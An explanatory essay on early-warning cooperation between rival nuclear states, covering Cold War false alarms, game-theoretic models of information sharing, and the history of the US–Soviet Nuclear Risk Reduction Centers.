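# Joint Early-Warning Centers and Shared Threat Assessments Between Rival States

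## What are joint warning centers and shared threat assessments, and what problem are they meant to solve?

A joint warning center is a place where staff from rival states work side by side on information about possible attacks. A shared threat assessment is a judgment of a danger that experts or officials from rival states draw up together. Both are forms of cooperation in early warning, which means detecting a possible attack or other danger soon enough to act on it. Satellites and radar detect missiles. Most of the history involves the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. As of 2019, the United States and Russia were the only two countries with full-scale missile warning systems, according to the Russian arms-control researcher Leonid Ryabikhin in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019).

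Governments guard their warning systems closely. The argument for sharing any part of them is that one state might otherwise act on a mistaken belief about another. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told his officers that their "main objective" was not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, found that senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the military and the Politburo feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike in 1983 under cover of NATO exercises. The West was not planning one, but an intelligence service ordered not to miss an attack will tend to see signs of one even when none is planned.

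Western officials show the same tendency. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyzed more than 60,000 assessments of uncertainty by some 2,000 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, believing things that turned out to be untrue. Two minutes of training improved their judgment significantly, though they were not asked to assess missile warnings.

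### Warning time and launch on warning

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the American system identifies an attack. Satellites first detect the infrared glow of burning rocket motors, and ground radars then track the missiles. Because the two steps rely on different physical effects, a fault that affects one is unlikely to affect the other.

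An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the older northern radars about 15. Submarines can fire from much closer. Blair (1997) noted that a single missile from a US submarine in the waters off Norway could put eight nuclear bombs over Moscow within 15 minutes. Officers need part of that time to interpret the warning. In 1979 the White House estimated that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

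The sensors also have to be sensitive enough to miss nothing, so they pick up many harmless events. Hart and Goldwater reported that in 1979 US command posts held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor readings or adjustments that involved no threat, and another 78 about detections that might have involved one. Four cases in 1979 and 1980 went up to the next level, a threat assessment conference, which brings in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None reached the last level, which brings in the president.

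Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when early-warning data shows an incoming attack, before the enemy can destroy them (Carnegie Moscow Center, 2015). It protects missiles in fixed silos, but leaders must decide whether to launch while a false alarm may still look exactly like a real warning.

How far Moscow has ever relied on launch on warning is less clear than people often assume. According to Pavel Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), Soviet planners considered it in the late 1960s but rejected it, preferring to absorb an attack and then retaliate. In peacetime their forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If an alarm came, the leadership could issue a "preliminary command" that opened the channels for sending one. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, typically nuclear detonations on Soviet soil.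 Moscow never tried to explain any of this to Washington.

Russia has since changed its published doctrine. The 2020 version lists the "receipt of reliable data" on a ballistic missile attack among the conditions for nuclear use, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig takes the wording as a clear sign that launch on warning is possible, but thinks it may be meant mainly to make an attacker less certain. The geography that made launch on warning a poor option for the Soviet Union has not changed. In the United States, the nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair dates the option to launch under attack to war plans of the late 1970s, and thinks it weakened earlier safeguards. McDermott (2026) argues that artificial intelligence and hypersonic missiles increase both the time pressure and the risk of misperception.

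### The false alarms of 1979 to 1995

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that runs missile warning from Colorado, showed a mass Soviet attack. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at three in the morning reporting about 250 missiles, then another reporting 2,200. He was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. By the end of the alert, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

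*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to Carter. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars, which were working normally, detected none. Brown wrote that officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes. A separate posting by the National Security Archive gives a more worrying timeline, in which NORAD concluded that an attack was under way eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens. The two versions are hard to reconcile, and Brown had an interest in vouching for the system.

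Software that simulated an attack, for testing NORAD's computers, crossed into the live display for reasons that nobody established. The popular explanation that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake is not quite right. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that tests could not reproduce the precise failure. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the episode was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Carter administration sent a reply that one of its own State Department advisers thought "gratuitously snotty".

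The next failure had a more mundane cause, a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly tested its lines to other command posts by sending messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, the chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two incoming missiles and then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers soon disbelieved the numbers, because no sensor had reported anything and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, the threat assessment conference took 32 minutes to end. The fault came back on 6 June while engineers were trying to reproduce it, and the crews started their engines again.

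In *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum to Carter, Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to unleashing nuclear war. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, told legislators in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, because starting bomber engines falls far short of launching an attack. But Soviet officers might have been watching. When journalists asked whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one and start a chain reaction, a US defense official could only hope that the Soviets had equally good safeguards.

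On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had formally entered service only nine months earlier mistakenly reported several missiles rising from the United States. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) put the number at five in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, checked the visual picture from the satellites, saw no launch, and reported a false alarm. He later explained that a surprise attack seemed unlikely, that a real American attack would involve far more missiles, and that he did not much trust the new equipment. Investigators reportedly blamed software that misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

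Podvig credits Petrov with a correct call but thinks the standard account, in which he averted a nuclear war, somewhat exaggerates the danger. The alarm had already gone up the chain automatically, and nothing suggests that the General Staff was preparing to treat it as real. At most, it could have led to the preliminary command.

The last case involved a real rocket, a Black Brant XII that American and Norwegian scientists launched from northern Norway on 25 January 1995 to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than any rocket previously launched from the site, and it climbed to about 1,500 kilometers in view of a Russian early-warning radar. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice most likely never reached the radar operators. In an interview for PBS's *Russian Roulette*, Blair said that the rocket's separating stages would have resembled those of a Trident, the American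 submarine missile, and that the operators passed the problem to their superiors.

Accounts differ on what happened next. According to Blair's 1997 article, the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, and his "nuclear briefcase", the terminal for authorizing a launch, was activated for emergency use for the first time. David Hoffman, in a *Washington Post* report reprinted in the Congressional Record (1998), took the incident as proof of how fragile the aging safeguards had become. Gottemoeller and Zhukov rank it as perhaps one of the closest calls so far. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age".

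Podvig doubts almost everything reported to have happened after the radar alarm. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed that the briefcases were activated that day. Podvig cites a 2014 message from Blair suggesting that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the next day. In an interview for Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), Podvig rated the danger at about 3 out of 10, because the Russian system is not built to launch anything in response to a single missile. The article also lists possible motives for exaggerating the incident. The war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's military image, and the officers who ran the warning system were trying to prevent a takeover by the missile forces.

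The skeptics have the stronger case. The dramatic version relies heavily on Yeltsin's own statement, and Yeltsin had reasons to make it. But Podvig's reassurance depends on Soviet procedures that Russia may since have changed. Norway sent a correct warning in good time, and the people who needed it apparently never saw it. Neither side disputes this, and it is the part of the episode that matters for cooperation.

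### Five forms of cooperation

Rivals can guard against such mistakes in several ways, which the table lists from least to most demanding.

| Form | What the parties share | Who interprets it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Messages that leaders or officials choose to send, usually in a crisis | The receiving government, alone | Little beyond the message itself |
| Notification | Facts about one's own activity in an agreed format, such as the date and area of a missile test | The receiving government, which can compare them with its own observations | The timing and pace of tests or exercises |
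| Data exchange | What one's own sensors have observed, raw or processed | Each side separately | The reach, sensitivity and gaps of the sensors |
| Joint warning center | Warning data, with staff of both sides in one place | Duty officers of both sides together, though each government still decides for itself | How officers tell a threat from noise, as well as the limits of the sensors |
| Shared threat assessment | Evidence and reasoning about a danger | Experts or officials of both sides, who have to agree on a judgment | Intelligence sources, working assumptions and private fears |

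A hotline is easy to agree to because it commits nobody to anything, but for the same reason the receiver has only the sender's word. Governments can at least agree in advance on what an urgent message will look like. A document published by the National Security Archive records a 1976 US–Soviet agreement on messages labeled NUCFLASH, a code word for nuclear incidents that carry a risk of war.

Notification is the most widespread form. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1988 to announce ballistic missile launches to each other. They send these notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a pair of linked national message centers. India and Pakistan notify each other of missile flight tests. China exchanges information about forces and exercises near its borders with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. The other side can also partly check a launch notification, because its radar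 will show if the announced rocket does not appear or flies somewhere else.

Exchanging early-warning data exposes a state far more than sharing its plans does, because the data reveals what its sensors can see. Ryabikhin cites a Russian newspaper report that by the end of 2014 Russia had three early-warning satellites left, one malfunctioning and the other two covering their targets for only a few hours a day. With an unfiltered feed from those satellites, the Pentagon would have known exactly when Russia had no satellite coverage. Processed data reveals less, but the receiver has to trust whoever processed it. Ryabikhin still favors exchange, and proposes that states regularly swap their catalogs of objects in orbit and open joint data centers to more countries.

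A joint warning center puts officers from rival states in the same room, so an officer who sees a strange track can ask a counterpart about it and hear whether the answer sounds rehearsed. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to build one in Moscow, the Joint Data Exchange Center, but never opened it.

The center's staff would have had minutes to identify a radar track. A shared threat assessment takes months and addresses broader questions, such as how far a third country's missiles will be able to fly in ten years. American and Russian experts have attempted that forecast for Iran. This form of cooperation is the most demanding because the parties have to sign the same conclusion. A government that signs gives up the freedom to describe the threat in whatever way suits its weapons budget or its diplomacy.

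### Which danger each form addresses

In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, the Harvard nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn (2026) distinguishes a leader's deliberate choice to use nuclear weapons from unauthorized use, escalation after an accident, and false alarm (which he labels "Deliberate decision, but mistake"). Three categories are enough for judging forms of cooperation: accident or misreading, deliberate attack, and a hazard that threatens both sides.

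The first four forms are meant to address accidents and misreadings. A notification removes the surprise before radar detects anything. A hotline message can explain an event that has already happened, and shared data or a joint center can help while the alarm is still in progress. None of these would have prevented the American failures of 1979 and 1980, since no announcement from Moscow could have stopped a chip from printing 2s. The Americans recognized those alarms as false because they had a second, independent set of sensors. The Soviet Union was in a worse position because it had no radars far enough forward to give its leaders extra minutes, so data from American satellites would have been very useful to Petrov's superiors in 1983. But the United States was the suspected attacker, and a state that was really attacking would have sent data showing no launch. The Norwegian rocket is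 an easier case for shared data, because the launch came from a third country and the Americans had no reason to hide it.

These arrangements offer very little protection against deliberate attack. An attacker can stay silent or lie, and a trusted channel makes the lie more useful. Gottemoeller and Zhukov claim success for the message centers only against miscalculation and misunderstanding, and accept that deliberate escalation may call for other strategies. One partial exception is preemption, which Bunn lists among the reasons for striking first. In preemption, a leader attacks in the belief that the other side is about to. The attack is deliberate, but the belief may be false, and a believable message or an agreed assessment could change it. The frightened Soviet leadership of 1983 lacked this kind of reassurance, a good reason to think that no attack was coming.

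The third danger is a hazard neither side creates on purpose. The standard example is nuclear terrorism. Bunn counts about 20 seizures of stolen highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the materials for a bomb. The senators who first proposed risk reduction centers in 1983 wanted Washington and Moscow in close contact during any terrorist incident. Ryabikhin suggests joint monitoring of dangerous objects falling from orbit. Shared threat assessment, supported by data exchange, fits this danger best because neither side is the suspect and both lose if the estimate is wrong. Bunn also lists AI systems outside human control as a possible cause of catastrophic harm. Joint AI forecasting, in which rivals would use AI to estimate the probability of future events, would be a new kind of shared threat assessment. Political conditions for any of this are poor now. By Bunn's account, almost all US–Russian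 dialogue has stopped, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear forces expired in February 2026, and Washington and Beijing have no strategic dialogue.

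## When does sharing information make rivals safer, and when does it not?

Washington and Moscow built their hotlines and message centers on the assumption that rivals who know more about each other are less likely to fight. Political scientists have worked out when this holds and when it doesn't. Much of that work starts from a puzzle that *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) made central to the field. War destroys things that both sides value, so two rational governments should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting, yet they sometimes fail to.

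### Private information

Fearon's example has two players dividing $100. If they go to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each. Both do better with any split that gives each at least $31. More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two states c_A and c_B, as shares of what they are fighting over. Both then prefer peace at any division that gives A more than p − c_A and less than p + c_B. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It exists even when one side is much stronger, because fighting always costs something.

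Disagreement about who would win can keep rivals from seeing the range of settlements that both would prefer to war. If both players are certain of victory, each values war at $80, so no division of the $100 would satisfy both. Some of this optimism is wishful thinking, and some arises because battles are hard to predict. But two fully rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so Fearon traces any rational disagreement to private information, facts that only one government knows, such as the condition of its army or how much it cares about a disputed province.

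If rival governments pooled what they knew in shared threat assessments, they would agree on the odds in a war and could see the bargains open to them. But each government wants a good deal as well as peace, so it may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it to keep the advantage of surprise.

Fearon uses the 1904 war between Japan and Russia to show why a state may be unable to share information that could prevent a war. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own largely untested army had improved. Most historians who have studied the case think Japan would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how it planned to win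 would have made Japan less likely to win.

### Cheap talk

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not in itself make the sender worse off. Cheap talk works well between people whose interests do not conflict. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) gives the example of telling a stranger the time, which nobody has a reason to lie about.

In Fearon's model of bargaining, state B can announce which interests it would fight for before state A decides how much to demand, but the announcement does not change the risk of war. If A demanded less whenever B sounded tough, B would sound tough even if it would never fight, so A would learn nothing from the announcement. A therefore makes the same demand as if B had said nothing.

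In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but Berlin had already discounted such warnings. Three days earlier the German secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor was hiding how firmly Germany backed Austria. He also avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because the question might have shown Germany to be the aggressor. Britain gave its stronger warning only on 29 July, when Austria and Germany would have found it harder to back down.

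Governments can make a threat more believable by doing something a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilizing troops or staking their reputation in public. Fearon points out that this may increase the danger. Mobilization convinces an opponent partly because it creates a real risk of war.

To reassure a rival, a state must send a signal that an attacker couldn't or wouldn't send. A message saying "we have launched nothing" isn't enough, because an attacker could send it too. Giving the rival's officers a live sensor feed might be enough, provided that nobody could doctor the feed in time.

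### Why a neutral messenger may not help

Kydd argues that an impartial outsider is often not the best person to carry a believable message. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, was trying to prevent a war over the Falkland Islands, which Argentina had just seized from Britain. Haig sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. "Why are you telling me this?" Galtieri replied. "The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false.

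A neutral mediator would not have solved this problem. In Kydd's model, a mediator has some evidence about whether one side will fight and advises the other side on how much to concede. If the mediator reports that the opponent is weak, the listener offers less and war becomes more likely. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore always report that the opponent is tough, and the listener, knowing this, ignores the report. The listener can believe a mediator who shares its interests to some extent, because that mediator would have advised it to stand firm if the evidence had supported doing so.

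Kydd's example of success is Viktor Chernomyrdin, the Russian envoy who went to Belgrade in June 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo. The Russians told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. But Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which Russia no longer shared Milošević's aims and the invasion threat mattered little. The theory has some statistical support, including a finding that neutral interventions are associated with longer conflicts than biased ones. Another dataset also supports it, but many of the mediators in that dataset were great powers, which could also have used bribes and threats.

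The right kind of messenger also depends on the task. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, found that a mediator cannot build trust between two sides if it is biased toward one of them or wants only cooperation. In a single encounter, the believable mediator has a stake in the issue, holds moderate views on it and is not too averse to conflict. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, argue that democratic governments are also more credible because they have more to lose by deceiving the parties, as their press is more likely to expose the attempt.

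None of these models deals with missile warning, but their reasoning applies to it. A neutral government that wanted above all to prevent a nuclear war would say "no attack is coming" whether or not its sensors showed one. In 1983, Soviet commanders would have had better reason to believe a friendly state with its own warning satellites, because it would have raised the alarm if missiles had been on the way. But hardly any other state had such satellites.

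### Dangers that information cannot remove

Fearon's other main explanation for war is the commitment problem, which can arise even when neither side is hiding anything. Both sides can see a bargain they would prefer to war, but at least one of them would have reason to break it later. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most prefer to shoot the other in the back. Neither can relax, because each knows what the other would most prefer.

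Suppose that in the $100 example, whoever strikes first wins 75% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either player ($75 minus the $20 cost), and no division of $100 gives both players $55. In Fearon's notation, no peaceful division is self-enforcing when p_f − p_s is larger than c_A + c_B, where p_f and p_s are A's chances of winning if it strikes first or second. More accurate information about these numbers would not help.

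Fearon doubts that many wars start in quite this way. European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of attacking in July 1914, but even they did not reason that one side would always want to strike. More plausibly, a first-strike advantage narrows the bargaining range and so makes other problems harder to solve. Early warning can reduce the advantage itself, because an attacker gains less by striking first if its target can reliably see the attack coming in time to protect its forces.

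In another version of the problem, each side wants to attack only if it expects the other to. Fearon thinks two states could easily resolve this by talking. That seems reasonable for a dispute that lasts for weeks, but less so for a false alarm, when officers have minutes to decide and cannot tell whether the other side is frightened or lying.

Shared assessments are least likely to keep the peace when a declining state is considering preventive war, which means attacking a rising rival because it expects worse terms later. The rising state would like to promise restraint, but the promise isn't credible because it will have good reason to demand more once it is stronger. Fearon stresses that such a war can happen even when the two states agree about their relative power, and partly because they agree. A joint forecast that one rival was about to become much stronger could therefore give the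 other a motive for war.

### The transparency–security trade-off

Japan could not have proved its strength in 1904 without losing some of it, an early example of what Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call the transparency–security trade-off. They ask why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons when doing so would save both sides money. They find the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state could prove it was not cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere.

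In their model, state A may monitor state B, and B may secretly invest in new weapons. Each attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. A catches a failed attempt with probability τ, which is higher if B lets inspectors in. In return for B's restraint, A offers better terms in their other disputes. B has no reason to cheat in secret as long as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is what the two sides save by avoiding conflict or an arms race, G is B's gain from having the new weapons rather than being punished for cheating, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the largest reward B could lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is detected. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. Better monitoring raises the left side, so a deal is possible only if τ reaches a minimum value, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

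An arms control deal between rivals A and B requires A to see enough of B's weapons program to detect cheating. Sometimes A's own spies and satellites are good enough, and the two can make a "closed" deal without inspectors. Otherwise B has to admit inspectors, who will see more than the weapons they came to count. B's security limits how much it can reveal, because if A learns too much, it will gain more by attacking or outbuilding B than by keeping the deal. If A needs to see more than B can safely show, no amount of inspection will satisfy both sides. Without this conflict, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The obstacle is a commitment problem, because A cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns.

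Coe and Vaynman test the theory on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. In one case, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, which Washington took as evidence of hidden weapons. To be sure that the programs had ended, inspectors needed access to the presidential palaces and to the office that had hidden the programs, which was also responsible for Saddam Hussein's personal security. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had already penetrated inspection teams. In recordings captured after the invasion, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

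Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open yard where any spy could see it, so checking the limits didn't require inspectors. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have shown France what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard" and made Britain's promise to defend France look empty.

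The Cold War cases follow the same pattern. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, and a similar agreement, SALT I, succeeded in 1972 after satellites had made it easier to count silos. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realized it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower inspections, including a sensor at one missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but revealed nothing technical about the others.

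The cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them for variety rather than at random, and mostly measure how severe policymakers thought the trade-off was. The 1987 treaty also complicates their claim that domestic politics is secondary. Soviet leaders dropped their objections largely because they had concluded that the military was using secrecy to cover up waste and incompetence. The factories had the same secrets as before, but the leaders' political judgment of the generals had changed. In a later book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that leadership changes and social unrest can make agreements between adversaries possible.

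Governments face the same dilemma with missile-warning data. The planners of the Joint Data Exchange Center intended to filter the data, but the more a government processes its data before sharing it, the less reason its rival has to believe it. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third-party monitor could help resolve the dilemma if both rivals trust it to report cheating and keep everything else secret.

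The trade-off looks worse for technologies with both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) find in *Dual Use Deception* that the more widely a technology is integrated into a state's military and economy, the more an inspection reveals. Artificial intelligence is close to the extreme case, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. Governments could still cooperate in more modest ways, such as by warning each other about a dangerous AI incident without allowing inspections of their data centers.

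### Why states wait

Secrecy can also delay cooperation until it is too late to be of much use. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil (2019) asks why arms control usually deals with weapons that at least one side already has, and rarely with those that either might develop. One reason is that nobody can foresee every danger. Canfil thinks the leading state also has a reason to wait. It keeps its work secret so that rivals cannot copy it, but when everyone hides their progress, it can't tell how close they are. By the time it finds out, the technology has usually emerged or is already in use, and the leader is stuck in a competition it cannot win. Early limits attract only unusually farsighted states that expect to lose their lead soon. Canfil supports this with a formal model, two little-known cases (weather weapons and systems for launching weapons from the deep sea) and data on agreements since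 1850.

Perry World House (2026), a global-affairs center at the University of Pennsylvania, cites Canfil's later journal article, *The Opacity Trap* (2026), for the point that states want to keep their options open early in adopting a technology. It also thinks people often overstate such obstacles. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so the military uses of AI covered by an agreement reached now would stay in flux for years rather than months.

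If Canfil is right, rivals are least willing to exchange information about AI when they most need to. A state that believes it is far ahead sees little to gain from an exchange, and has no reliable way to check whether it really is ahead.

### Why the same evidence can lead to different conclusions

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. A prior is the probability someone assigns to an event before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is the probability they assign afterwards. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

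Two parties can learn from each other's estimates without sharing the evidence behind them. In its summary of a paper by Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, the economics website Econlib explains that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. If a careful colleague has seen different data and still thinks an attack is unlikely, an analyst has reason to revise their own estimate, and the colleague should do the same on hearing the analyst's. Fearon notes that, as a result, fully rational states could not knowingly disagree about who would win a war.

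Rivals violate nearly every condition. Their estimates are not common knowledge, because governments keep the real ones secret and publish whatever suits them. Officials also reason imperfectly, as the NATO officials in the 2025 study did when they were overconfident. A joint warning center could reduce the secrecy a little, but a shared prior is harder to arrange. Andropov's KGB, for example, began with a much higher estimate of the danger than Washington did.

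### A worked example

To see how much the prior probability of an attack matters, consider a hypothetical sensor that detects 99% of attacks and has a 0.1% chance of giving a false alarm when there is no attack.

In calm times, officers might put the prior chance of an attack at 1 in 100,000. Over 10 million such occasions, there would be 100 attacks. The sensor would catch 99 of them but also give about 10,000 false alarms, so an alarm would mean about a 1% chance of attack.

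If a crisis raises the prior to 1 in 100, the same number of occasions would include 100,000 attacks. The same sensor would detect 99,000 of them and give 9,900 false alarms, so an alarm would mean about a 91% chance of attack. Two officers who shared every reading but started with these different priors would reach opposite conclusions without either making an arithmetic mistake.

Next, the suspected attacker sends a "no launch" report. If an attacker could fake the report, it would arrive whether or not missiles were on the way, so it changes neither figure. Now suppose the report is tamper-evident, meaning that any interference with it would show. If it always reads "no launch" when there is no attack, wrongly reads "no launch" in 5% of attacks, and errs independently of the first sensor, then a "no launch" reading divides the odds of an attack by 20.

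| What the officers have | Chance of attack in calm times | Chance of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm alone | about 1% | about 91% |
| An alarm and a "no launch" report that an attacker could fake | about 1% | about 91% |
| An alarm and a tamper-evident "no launch" report | about 0.05% | about 33% |

The tamper-evident report lowers the estimated chance of attack by more percentage points in a crisis than in calm times. But it is conclusive only in calm times, when about 99 in 100 alarms are false even before the report is considered and officers can safely stand down. In a crisis, the report still leaves a one-in-three chance of nuclear attack, which would satisfy nobody, though it might persuade a leader to wait for the next radar reading. To lower that chance to 1%, the same as for an alarm without a report in calm times, the report could be wrong in only about one attack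 in 1,000.

Sharing information helps most in calm times, and it helps in a crisis only if the data are hard to fake. If even one attacker in ten could defeat the seal on the data, the chance of attack in the crisis would rise from 33% to about 59%.

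## What did the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers become, and have they reduced risk?

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs) in Washington and Moscow formally began operating on 1 April 1988. The senators who proposed them had wanted a more ambitious arrangement, in which officials in both capitals would watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident and would regularly discuss nuclear doctrine, the principles on which each side would use its weapons.

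### From crisis center to message link

In 1982 Senators Sam Nunn, John Warner and Henry Jackson sponsored a measure requiring the Pentagon to study ways to reduce the risk of a nuclear confrontation. One idea was a US–Soviet "crisis control center". According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 1984), Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger replied in April 1983 that a multinational center in a neutral country was infeasible and a US–Soviet one premature. The Pentagon feared that Soviet officials would use a center for spying and disinformation, and that it would slow decisions when speed mattered most. It also did not want to give Moscow a legitimate channel for taking up any crisis it liked. Weinberger recommended smaller steps, such as adding fax capability to the hotline, and President Reagan accepted them.

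A working group that Nunn and Warner had set up thought this was not enough. Its members included Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, and James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary. On 23 November 1983 they called for 24-hour centers in both capitals, with each side posting liaison officers to the other's center as a first step toward joint staffing. Gottemoeller and Zhukov call the proposal prescient because they date it to several months before the crises of autumn 1983, but the November date, which comes from the Senate committee, is after those crises.

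A 1984 Senate resolution listed five possible jobs for the centers: agreeing on procedures in case a third party used a nuclear weapon, keeping in touch during such an incident, sharing information about terrorists seeking nuclear material, explaining military activities that might look threatening in a crisis, and discussing doctrine and forces. The State Department asked to put the idea off until its smaller proposals had made more progress.

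Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed at their 1985 Geneva summit to have experts study the idea, and their foreign ministers signed an agreement on 15 September 1987. Of the five jobs, the agreement required only part of one, giving advance notice of military activities, and at first this requirement covered only missile launches. Each government runs its own center. The U.S. State Department wrote in its notes to the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) that the centers were not "intended to have a crisis management role".

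Accounts differ on why so little of the plan survived. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, several American commentators suspected the Reagan administration of shrinking the proposal in order to limit Congress's influence over the negotiations. CIA reports from the talks put more of the responsibility on Moscow. American delegates had suggested various roles for the centers, including giving notice of military exercises, but the Soviet delegates insisted on limiting them to nuclear matters.

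Both accounts may be true, but the Soviet position explains less. A wish to discuss only nuclear matters cannot be why the agreement left out nuclear doctrine, which is itself a nuclear matter. The administration's reluctance, however, was on record four years before the signing. A Reagan Library (1987) statement names Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, as one of the two heads of the American delegation, and his department had called the centers premature.

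Joint staffing failed for a different reason, the trade-off between transparency and security. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord* (1987) reported that negotiators had considered putting Soviet and American officials in both centers, but dropped the idea because the rooms would also contain sensitive military communications equipment.

Some supporters of the original plan would not have seen the result as a defeat. Barry Blechman, a member of the working group, had already recommended a modest start. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, Blechman and Krepon (1986) proposed that the centers begin as a "clearinghouse" for notifications and that their staffs later plan jointly for nuclear terrorism. They advised against using the centers to settle disputes, even in a crisis. The 1987 agreement created the clearinghouse, but the joint planning never followed.

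### How a notification travels

At first the centers carried launch notices that two agreements from the early 1970s already required. The Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement of 1988 extended the requirement to every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The launching state must give the planned date, the launch area and the impact area at least 24 hours ahead.

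When the United States plans a missile test, American officials enter the details in a format both governments agreed on in advance. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe such notices as in essence preauthorized, so nobody has to ask a senior official whether to tell the Russians. Under the original procedures, an operator in Washington first contacted a counterpart in Moscow over a text line called an orderwire, then sent the notice as an encrypted fax by satellite. The encryption used random data from floppy disks, and each side delivered the key material through its embassy.

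The Americans sent their notices in English and the Soviets sent theirs in Russian, so the sender never had to vouch for a translation, but the receiver needed linguists on duty at all hours. When a Russian notice reaches Washington, a watch officer at the State Department translates it immediately and distributes it to the relevant agencies. The Russian center is in the Ministry of Defense, much closer to the people who run the radars.

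The equipment has changed since then. *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023) describes a windowless room on the fifth floor of the State Department where a handful of officers watch a wall of large monitors. The lines to Russia run through both satellites and undersea cables, and the center has two backup sites. Every two hours, the staff test the line by contacting a person at the other end, who replies in a mix of Russian and uneven English. These tests should alert both sides to a failure within two hours, probably not during an emergency.

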